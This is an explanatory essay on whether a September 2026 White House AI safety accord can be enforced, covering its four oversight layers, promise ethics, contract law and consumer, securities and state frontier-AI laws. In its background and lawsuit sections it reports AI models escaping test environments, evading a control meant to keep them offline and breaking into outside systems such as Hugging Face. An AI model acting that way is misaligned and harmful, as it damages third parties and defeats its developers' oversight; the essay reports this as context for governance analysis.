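# Enforceability of the White House AI accord of September 2026

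## What was signed on 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short, voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI. President Donald Trump and leaders of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Under the accord, a company that builds such models should put controls on them, have an internal team monitor those controls, bring in an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

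Trump called the accord "morally binding". If an agreement is legally binding, a court or an agency can order a party to do what it agreed to, or penalise it for failing to. Trump's phrase suggests a weaker obligation, one that rests on having given one's word and is backed at most by conscience and reputation. Whether anyone could enforce such an obligation depends on whether an outsider can tell what would count as a breach, detect one and act on it, which depends largely on what the signatories wrote down.

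The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that name for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Researchers usually use the term to mean a machine far cleverer than any human. On the day of the signing, Trump also issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI" in official correspondence and documents, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

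### The run-up

Over the summer of 2026, three of the six companies disclosed that their models had gone beyond their permitted limits. In August OpenAI explained how one of its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The model had got around an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Several developers were also calling for the industry to pace its work on frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most vocal, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On the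 day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke during a keynote by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet".

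The idea for the response seems to have come from the industry. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports in Semafor and Politico, traces it to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the idea grew out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the executives could put to Trump when they next met. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it among the other guests.

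None of the sources for this account spoke on the record, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But Semafor had three sources and Politico five, and the two versions agree on Zuckerberg's role. Two of Politico's sources added that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text before the lunch. If these accounts are right, the head of one of the companies wrote the first draft of the standard his own company would have to meet, which may partly explain why the text specifies so little.

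### The text

The document has two pages, according to Mascellino, and one of them holds the signatures, which is why some reports describe it as a one-page document. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, late on the day of the signing. Its heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some news outlets used as the accord's name.

The signatories begin by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and for earning the trust of its customers and the public while doing so. They add that companies that train and deploy frontier models need robust processes for resolving problems promptly. They then set out the four layers, whose wording is largely reproduced in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

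The first layer consists of internal controls. A company should use them to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended), in training and in deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clause that Mascellino connects with the summer's disclosures. This clause comes closer to describing a result than anything else in the four layers, but it commits a company only to having robust controls with that purpose. If one of its models broke into a hospital's network, the company could reply that the controls were in place and had failed. Such a failure is plausible, since the leading laboratories had guardrails of this kind before the accord, as Deutscher notes, and the model that breached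 Hugging Face got past one of them.

For the second layer, the company should "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that any problems get fixed. The clause does not specify how many people the team has, what they may look at, or whether they can delay a model's release, so the company decides.

The third layer is an external auditor. Each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This presumably means as the company intended, because the accord contains no outside standard. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on weak controls if they worked as the company had designed them.

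In the fourth layer, an independent board committee should oversee the arrangement. The committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it has to ensure that the company deals with whatever they find. The text mentions no other recipient of audit reports. The signatories say the four layers together will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. Customers and the public would have to base that confidence on knowing that the layers exist, since no clause lets them see the results.

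*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire story by the Indian agency ANI published on webindia123, says that companies "must" do these things and that the document "mandates" them. The accord itself uses "should". Mascellino keeps that word in his summary, and Deutscher goes further, treating the layers as recommendations. The signatories use "will" only for a single promise about their own conduct, that they will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices and update them as models become more capable. According to Deutscher, the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with contributions from several AI companies and more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 firms, which the signatories could build on.

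The closing lines are stronger than the "should" used in the layers. They first raise the possibility of legal duties: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Basu calls this reference vague, and it commits nobody to supporting a bill. But the signatories then declare that, whether or not anyone requires it of them, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor could therefore hardly claim that it had only endorsed the idea of auditing, though it could still say that it had not hired one yet, because the text sets no dates.

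The accord sets no deadlines and, as Stan observes, no penalties. Duball found that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce the commitments. No official or agency is responsible for checking on the companies. The signatories named no auditor, and the only qualification they set for one is independence.

They also left "frontier model" undefined, although a workable description was available. An executive order of June 2026 had required a separate voluntary framework (the June framework) for developers of "covered frontier models". The administration reportedly completed that framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Without a similar definition in the accord, a company can decide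 for itself that a smaller model, or a reworked version of an old one, falls outside it.

### Who signed and who did not

Five chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; Altman was speaking at its developer conference that day. Trump also signed, so there are seven signatures but six companies, which probably explains why press reports give different totals.

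The reports also differ on the name of Musk's company. Most, including those by Basu and Duball, call it xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* says Musk attended the meeting for SpaceX. Since xAI is SpaceX's AI business, both names refer to the same signatory.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, even though Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both came to the lunch, Stan reports. That somewhat weakens the remarks about industry unity that followed. Zuckerberg told reporters outside the White House that this was an accord "that the whole industry could come to", and Huang spoke of developers "moving together as one". The text opens with the responsibility of "every company", but a pledge of this kind is backed only by its signatories' word, so it does not commit Microsoft or Amazon to anything.

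### The case for a voluntary pact

The administration defended the accord's lack of legal force as a choice. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves and said he had already seen "tremendous self-policing". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him as saying of the one-page text, "It's almost like a constitution". That comparison overstates the accord, which sets up no public body, whereas the United States Constitution sets up courts and a legislature and gives them powers.

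Trump backed the praise with a practical argument. Because the models are so complex, he said in remarks that Duball quotes, "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If outsiders cannot make sense of a frontier model, government inspectors will not do much good, and only the people who built it are in a position to check it. This argument has some merit, but it fits badly with the accord that Trump had just signed, because the third layer depends on outsiders who can judge whether a company's controls work. The external audit has little value unless such people exist, and if they do, a public agency could presumably hire some of them.

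Speaker Johnson gave a different reason for holding back on legislation. He said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals drawn up by an earlier House task force, and that consensus remained "elusive". On this view, a statute would be out of date soon after it passed, while a group of companies that meets regularly could revise its standards much faster. However, the companies could also relax those standards. Duball sees the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump still opposes federal legislation.

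The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu read as a claim that the job was done. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said that AI carries "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg, who helped draft the accord, also called it a start and said it was not the only thing the industry would ever do. Outside the White House, Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether. He told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm that the companies' unsafe decisions cause Americans.

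Trump said that the White House was considering a 10-person committee on AI safety and that he would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week, Deutscher reports. He also warned that if models are not "used for the good", "I believe we are going to nab them." He listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies for that work. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for deceiving their customers. Trump's warning was about people who misuse AI, and he made no such threat against a company that signs the accord and then skips the audit.

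## Whether a "morally binding" pledge creates an obligation

A company that signs the accord and then skips the audit may have done something wrong even if no agency takes action against it. Whether it did wrong depends on what "binding" means, and people use the word in three senses.

A court or an agency can enforce a legally binding agreement. If an agreement is politically binding, a government can respond to a breach by other means, such as withholding contracts or threatening to legislate. Making a morally binding promise is itself a reason to keep it, even if no one would react to a breach.

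An agreement can be binding in one of these ways and not in the others. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered borders, cooperation and human rights, on the understanding that it was not a treaty. No court could enforce it, but Western governments and Soviet dissidents cited it against Moscow for years. A signing ceremony is therefore weak evidence of a legal duty, but people can still use a document without legal force to press its signatories to keep their commitments.

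The accord's political force depends more on the administration than on the text. Trump signed it himself, so a company that openly ignored it would embarrass him. He could put pressure on the company in many ways, but only if he wanted to. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the meeting showed a government listening to concerns "without backing off from its stance that regulations inhibit innovation", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). An administration with that outlook may not be keen to punish a company for lacking an auditor.

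### What the promise asks of a company and of its chief executive

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. For David Hume, and later John Rawls, promising is a useful social practice, and people who break their promises take advantage of the trust that others maintain. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), locates the wrong in how the person who breaks a promise treats the person they made it to. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect something, knowing that the other wants to be able to count on it and intending to reassure them. On Scanlon's account, the first person must then deliver, largely regardless of the words they used, unless the other releases them or they have some special justification.

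The accord fits that description fairly well. The public wanted reassurance, and the companies set out to provide it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the signing, three-quarters of Americans thought that AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. Zuckerberg told reporters that "we wanna give the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, and he called the terms "principles and commitments", according to Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The same article reported that the companies had agreed to outside audits. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) went further, reporting that they had committed to ensuring the safety of their systems. If Scanlon is right, a company that meant to give people that impression can't escape the moral obligation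 by pointing to the word "should".

It is less clear to whom the companies made the promise, which matters because only the person who received a promise can release whoever made it. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which suggests that the six promised one another. If so, they could all agree at one of their meetings to drop the audits, and nobody would have grounds to complain. But if they promised the public, they can't release themselves, and it is hard to see who could. The second reading seems better, since the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence.

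It is also unclear who made the promise, because individuals signed the accord but wrote that their companies were committed. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that "only people can have responsibilities". On his view, the six executives would bear the moral obligation, and a successor who had signed nothing would not. By contrast, the philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company has an internal decision structure, meaning its rules about who decides what and on which grounds, and that acts carried out through this structure belong to the company itself. French's view fits better with how people treat companies' promises. If Google's next chief executive cancelled the audits, few people would excuse it because Pichai had made the promise.

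French's view also separates what the company owes from what the executive owes. The company has to hire the auditor, pay for the internal team and keep both going when the management changes. The executive has to use the powers of the office to make this happen, and should not have signed without meaning to. For most of the accord the two duties coincide, because a chief executive can normally hire an auditor or set up a team. But board committees are created by the directors, who also supervise the chief executive, so Pichai or Amodei could promise only to ask for one and argue for it. If the board refused, the company would have broken its promise even though its chief executive had done everything possible. Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, could probably get his committee, but that control makes it harder to believe that the committee would be independent.

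### The argument that the accord creates no legal duty

Companies usually acquire legal duties of this sort from a statute, a government order or regulation based on one, or a contract. The accord is not a statute or an order. It is arguably not a contract either, because the signatories stated opinions, which nobody can breach, and the document lacks the definite terms and the exchange that a contract needs.

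Connor Martin argues much of this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published two days after the signing. Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, so he has experience writing agreements that companies must keep. He finds nothing in the accord that legally compels any signatory to change its behaviour.

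He is clearly right that the accord does not have the force of a law or an executive order. Congress did not vote on it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the executive order Trump signed that day was the one on terminology. Putting the four layers into an executive order would not have been enough to bind companies. Such orders direct federal agencies, and a president can use one to command a private company only where Congress or the Constitution has given him that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because he had no such authority.

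The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. Someone who says everybody should give to charity but gives nothing is a hypocrite, but hasn't broken a promise, unlike someone who says "I will give $100 by Friday" and doesn't. Similarly, a company that never hires an auditor hasn't contradicted its statement that companies should have one. At most, it has given people reason to doubt that it meant what it wrote.

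Martin points out one exception, the promise that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The companies would plainly break this promise if they went two years without meeting. Short of that, a breach would be hard to show, because "regularly" could mean every month or every year, and they could meet for a decade without agreeing on a standard. American courts are generally unwilling to enforce an agreement to reach an agreement later.

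The companies also had their own reasons for wanting to meet. In an essay that set off much of September's debate on AI safety, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust limits on cooperation between competitors so that the laboratories could work together on safety. Martin thinks it unclear whether Trump endorsed that idea by signing, though he says the signature could plausibly signal that antitrust enforcers would tolerate such cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly in talks already, so the firmest word in the accord applies to something at least three of the companies were doing anyway.

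The accord's last line is a second, more important exception. In the full sentence, printed by webindia123, "we believe" introduces the claim that the controls and audits are critical to a safe future, and the sentence ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A lawyer for one of the companies could argue that "we believe" also applies to the ending, but that would be an odd reading, since a company doesn't hold beliefs about whether it is committed to something. "Committed to" is softer than "will", and companies say they are committed to all sorts of things, but here "this" refers to four fairly specific steps. The accord therefore contains more than opinions, and the case against a legal duty has to rest on contract law.

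American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side gives its promise or performance in exchange for the other's. The contract's terms must also be certain enough for a court to tell whether a party has broken them and what remedy to order.

The accord may contain an exchange among the six companies, even though Trump signed it without promising them anything in the published terms. The companies signed together, and one promise can be consideration for another. Perhaps Anthropic agreed to audits because Meta did, and vice versa. That would count as an exchange, and it would fit Trump's remark about the companies policing each other.

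The point about definite terms is much stronger. Courts do fill gaps in agreements, for instance by assuming a reasonable time when the parties forgot to set a date. But no judge could determine from the accord what "robust internal controls" on a frontier model are, or how often the auditor should visit. The parties' intent also matters. Under the Restatement, people can make a contract without thinking about the law, but a sign that they want no legal consequences may prevent one. "Morally binding" is a very clear sign of that. The phrase is Trump's, not the companies', but any company taken to court over the accord would quote it.

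Even if a court found a contract, a rival that sued would have to show what it had lost, and it is hard to say what Meta would lose if Google had no auditor.

Under the contract law doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can also enforce a promise that nobody paid for if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system because the developer had promised an outside audit, then lose patient records when the system failed. The hospital would have to show that the promise was clear enough to rely on, and that it had relied on the accord rather than the price or the sales pitch. Such a claim seems unlikely to succeed. The hospital may have a better chance under laws against misleading customers or investors, but the duty would then come from those laws and not from the accord.

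Martin's conclusion therefore holds, but more because the terms are vague and nobody seems to have intended them to be enforceable in court than because of the words "believe" and "should."

### The test for foreign-investment agreements

Martin also proposes judging the accord by a standard from his old job. When a foreign investment in an American business creates a security risk, CFIUS can negotiate an agreement with the companies to reduce it. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. CFIUS can fine companies that breach these agreements. In 2024 it announced that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for a breach, in a case about unauthorised access to sensitive data.

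A safeguard on AI models would count as effective if carrying it out lowered the risk. It is verifiable if an outsider can establish that the company has carried it out, monitorable if the outsider can keep checking over time, and enforceable only if someone has the power to penalise a company that doesn't comply. Martin finds promising ideas in the accord but thinks it leaves others to meet these conditions. The four layers don't all fall short in the same way.

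| Layer | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Depends on the controls; models got past some in the summer of 2026 | Hardly: "robust" has no measure, and outsiders mostly learn of failures | By the company and its auditor only | No |
| Internal team | Only if it can get problems fixed over the objections of product teams | In part: a company can show that the team exists, but its real influence is hard to see | Inside the company only | No |
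| External auditor | Could be, if independent and given enough access | Yes, on the basic point: a company either has an auditor or doesn't | Poorly: no set frequency and no published reports | No |
| Board committee | Could be, since directors can overrule executives | Largely: listed companies usually disclose their committees | In part: membership is visible, its handling of audit reports isn't | No |

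The last column is the same throughout because the accord has no penalties and nobody to impose them. In the verification column, the auditor and the committee do best because an outsider can easily check whether a company has them. The internal controls do worst, although they are the only layer that acts directly on the models. A company could therefore satisfy every outside check that the accord makes possible and still have poor controls. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International. That would improve the monitoring of all four layers, though the agency would still need the power to penalise companies.

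The test is useful for seeing what each layer lacks. An auditor clause, for example, could become much easier to monitor with a yearly schedule and a published summary, neither of which requires a statute. The test is arguably unfair to a voluntary pledge, however. CFIUS gets strict terms because companies want their deals to go through and the committee can stand in the way. Nobody had to sign the accord to get a deal approved, so the accord was never likely to pass the test. Martin himself compares it with the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, which he considers more detailed.

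### Two hard cases

Suppose a signatory still has not hired an auditor some time after the ceremony. This doesn't breach the "should" sentence, but the signatory has failed to do something that, according to the last line, it was committed to doing. It can answer that it is still looking, which is an acceptable answer only for a while. If the accord were a contract, a court would require the signatory to act within a reasonable time. The same standard makes sense for a moral promise, because someone who puts off a promise forever is in effect refusing to keep it.

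It is harder to say when a company runs out of time to hire an auditor. The most plausible deadline is probably the release of its next frontier model. The audit is meant to show whether the controls on such models work, so a company that releases one with no auditor in place has gone ahead without the check it promised. It could still say, correctly, that the accord doesn't make release conditional on an audit. The case would be simpler if the company publicly announced that it would not hire an auditor, because it would have broken its word that day.

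If another signatory hired its own subsidiary as auditor, it could only weakly defend the choice by arguing that the subsidiary has separate management and that nobody defined "independent". The signatories used that word for both the auditor and the assessments, and they also called the auditor "external", as the wording in the Free Press Journal shows. A firm that takes orders from the company it audits is neither independent nor external in any ordinary sense. The missing definition causes trouble in closer cases, such as an auditor that earns most of its income from one laboratory.

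If the last line is a commitment, the second company has broken it and cannot use timing as an excuse. Its auditor is not independent, but it has still done slightly more than the company with no auditor, yet it is more clearly in breach. An executive who only wanted to avoid being accused of breaking the accord would do better to keep postponing. In practice the second company might also escape the accusation, because outsiders would need to find out who owns the auditing firm, and the signatories did not agree to disclose even the firm's name.

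### Newsweek's objection

In a commentary summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek attacked Trump and the companies for relying on morality to regulate what it described as one of the most transformative and potentially devastating tools ever known. It argued that AI is fundamentally unable to conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms.

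The companies made the promises in the accord, which places no requirements on AI models. A company can promise to manage a model responsibly, just as a dam operator can promise to inspect a dam, whether or not the thing being managed understands morality. The complaint that models have no grasp of morality, even if true, is therefore irrelevant to whether the pledge binds the companies.

The complaint about boardrooms is more serious. A company has no conscience, and its executives answer to investors who may care more about growth. If a moral obligation worked only through the consciences of six executives, it would give the public little protection. Trump's own account relies on something close to that. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he said the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

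A public promise also changes what other people can do. Before 29 September, somebody who wanted Nvidia to let in an outside auditor had to argue that it should. Afterwards, they could point to Huang's signature and ask who the auditor is. Customers can ask this during a purchase, journalists at a press conference and members of Congress at a hearing. Employees can ask too, and some of them will speak up even when it hurts them. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This pressure can work even if the board isn't virtuous, as long as the company minds being caught breaking its promise.

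This reply explains how a moral obligation could have some effect on a company that doesn't care about morality, but it works best for commitments that outsiders can check. If Google refused to say whether it had an auditor, people would suspect that it didn't. But if it said that its controls were robust, outsiders couldn't tell whether that was true, and they would have no broken promise to point to until something went wrong.

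## Existing laws that could attach consequences to a broken pledge

A promise that no court would enforce as a contract can still get a company into legal trouble. American law penalises companies that mislead their customers or investors. Some states penalise AI developers for false statements about safety, and a government agency can write a pledge into the contracts it signs. Most of what follows about the accord is inferred from how lawyers have applied these laws to earlier pledges and to other statements by AI companies. Corporate lawyers see a risk in pledges generally. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

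### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so customers and rivals can't sue under it. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to show that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers. What the company said, did or left out must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC generally presumes that safety claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

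A law-firm commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could use this power to enforce the pledges that seven AI companies made at the Biden White House. Senior officials had affirmed the pledges in public, and some companies repeated them on their websites. The pledges' wording left "wiggle room", but the FTC judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer. The FTC had also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as the Safe Harbor programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

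One of the commentary's examples is an FTC case that Google agreed in 2012 to pay $22.5 million to settle. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that, with the default settings, it would not track them with advertising cookies. It had also said that it followed an advertising industry code requiring members to disclose how they collect data. The FTC alleged that neither statement was true. Google had to pay only because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the FTC can usually get an order to stop, often lasting 20 years, but no fine. A company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. A signatory that misled the public about its auditor would therefore probably pay nothing the first time, but it would risk fines for any later deception that the order covered.

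The 2023 argument applies fairly well to the accord. Prokerala and MercoPress reported that the companies had agreed to audits and committed to safety, and if journalists read the accord that way, a reasonable consumer might too. It is harder to show that the accord affected anyone's choices. Few people subscribe to a chatbot because of a document on Truth Social, and Nvidia sells most of its chips to other businesses. The FTC's case would be much stronger if a company repeated the pledge on a product page.

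The case would also be stronger if the pledge had a date. "Each company should have an auditor" is an opinion, and it misleads people only if the company doesn't hold that opinion, which the FTC could hardly prove without internal emails. A company that says "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" is telling customers what it intends to do and by when, and after that date it can't claim that it is still within a reasonable time. Missing the date would not by itself prove deception, since the company might have tried and failed. But if it had never approached an audit firm or set aside any money, the FTC could argue that it never meant to keep the promise.

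The FTC may not want to bring such a case. In December 2025 its only two commissioners, both Republicans, set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that the previous commission had accused of helping people write fake reviews. They cited the White House's AI policy, according to Mintz (2026), another law firm. That decision is weak evidence of how they would treat broken promises, because they objected to blaming a toolmaker for what its users might do. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broad view of deception in AI. Under it, according to Inside Privacy, a company could be deceiving people if it deliberately designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from what users reasonably expect. But the White House now directly orders policy outcomes from the FTC, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, and Trump left the agency off his list of enforcers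 on the day of the signing. An FTC case against a signatory would therefore probably require Trump to approve it, or at least not to object.

Most states have their own laws against deceptive practices, which give their attorneys general powers much like the FTC's. California is already using its law against OpenAI, a signatory. It announced a subpoena to the company on 30 September, the day after the signing, and sued in November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own policies. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows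 penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up if a court counts each customer who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation.

These are allegations, and they concern OpenAI's own statements, not the accord. But the same theory would apply to a signatory that told the public it had "robust internal controls" and didn't. If the court accepts the theory, boasting about internal controls would become riskier, because the state can demand internal records that a journalist or a customer would never see. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's power to demand records has limits, though. The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents.

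### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false statement even if they have never used the product. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They must also have relied on the statement, but courts generally presume reliance for widely traded shares because the price reflects public information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have long been listed, so the rule clearly covers what they tell the market. Atleson, Walker and Forni (2026), three lawyers at DLA Piper, report that investors, consumers and regulators have already brought many cases over misleading claims about AI.

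The accord itself would be a poor basis for such a case. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Most of the accord is opinion in this sense. Its closing commitment is more than an opinion, but courts often dismiss general commitments as too vague for investors to rely on. A federal appeals court did so in 2019 with the insurer Cigna's statements about its compliance policies.

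The SEC has, however, acted on specific reassurances about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million after the SEC accused it of assuring the public after a fatal crash that the 737 MAX was safe, even though it knew that part of the flight control system posed a continuing safety issue. A statement to investors that an independent auditor had found a company's controls to be working would resemble Boeing's assurances much more than Cigna's.

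A dated promise is less useful to investors than to the FTC. A 1995 statute protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and plans, such as "We will hire an auditor by 31 December", if they add meaningful warnings or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Investors would have a stronger case over a claim about the present, such as "an independent auditor reviews our models". They would also need to show a loss, and it is doubtful that Nvidia's shares would fall on the news that it had no auditor. A lawsuit is more likely after an accident, when the share price has dropped and lawyers review what the company said about its controls.

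The rules are stricter for a company that is about to go public. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without showing that the company knew it was false, and the 1995 protection for statements about plans doesn't apply to an initial offering. This matters most for Anthropic, whose leaked filing for a public offering Martin discusses in his Council on Foreign Relations article. If Anthropic told buyers that the four layers were in place when they weren't, it could have to compensate them for a fall in the share price. Its lawyers would therefore want to verify the claim or remove it. A signatory that stays private faces much less of this pressure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls on Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting.

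### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to providing the legal consequences that the accord lacks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, and most of it has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That probably covers every signatory except perhaps Nvidia, which has enough revenue but may not have trained a model with that much computing.

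Such a developer has to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside evaluators and how its internal governance ensures compliance with the framework. These subjects overlap with the accord's four layers. As with the accord, the company decides what to promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this design as one in which companies, which have much of the expertise, are trusted to choose their own practices, while public bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim.

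Unlike the accord, SB 53 lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A signatory that copied the accord into its framework, changing "should" to "will", would allow California to enforce it. The accord includes no request to do this, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it. A million dollars is very little for a company like Google, though an official finding that it had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

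The law also has a gap where legal backing for the accord would matter most. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover the OpenAI hack. This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. California's lawsuit against OpenAI therefore relies on the older, more general laws.

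New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, works similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and announced penalties for failing to file required reports or making false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force when the companies signed the accord. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

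The Trump administration has been trying to get rid of state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Department of Commerce to list those it found most objectionable. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override the states' own, and told agencies to consider withholding grants from states. But the order doesn't override any state law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Congress could do that, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure against state AI laws from a bill (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

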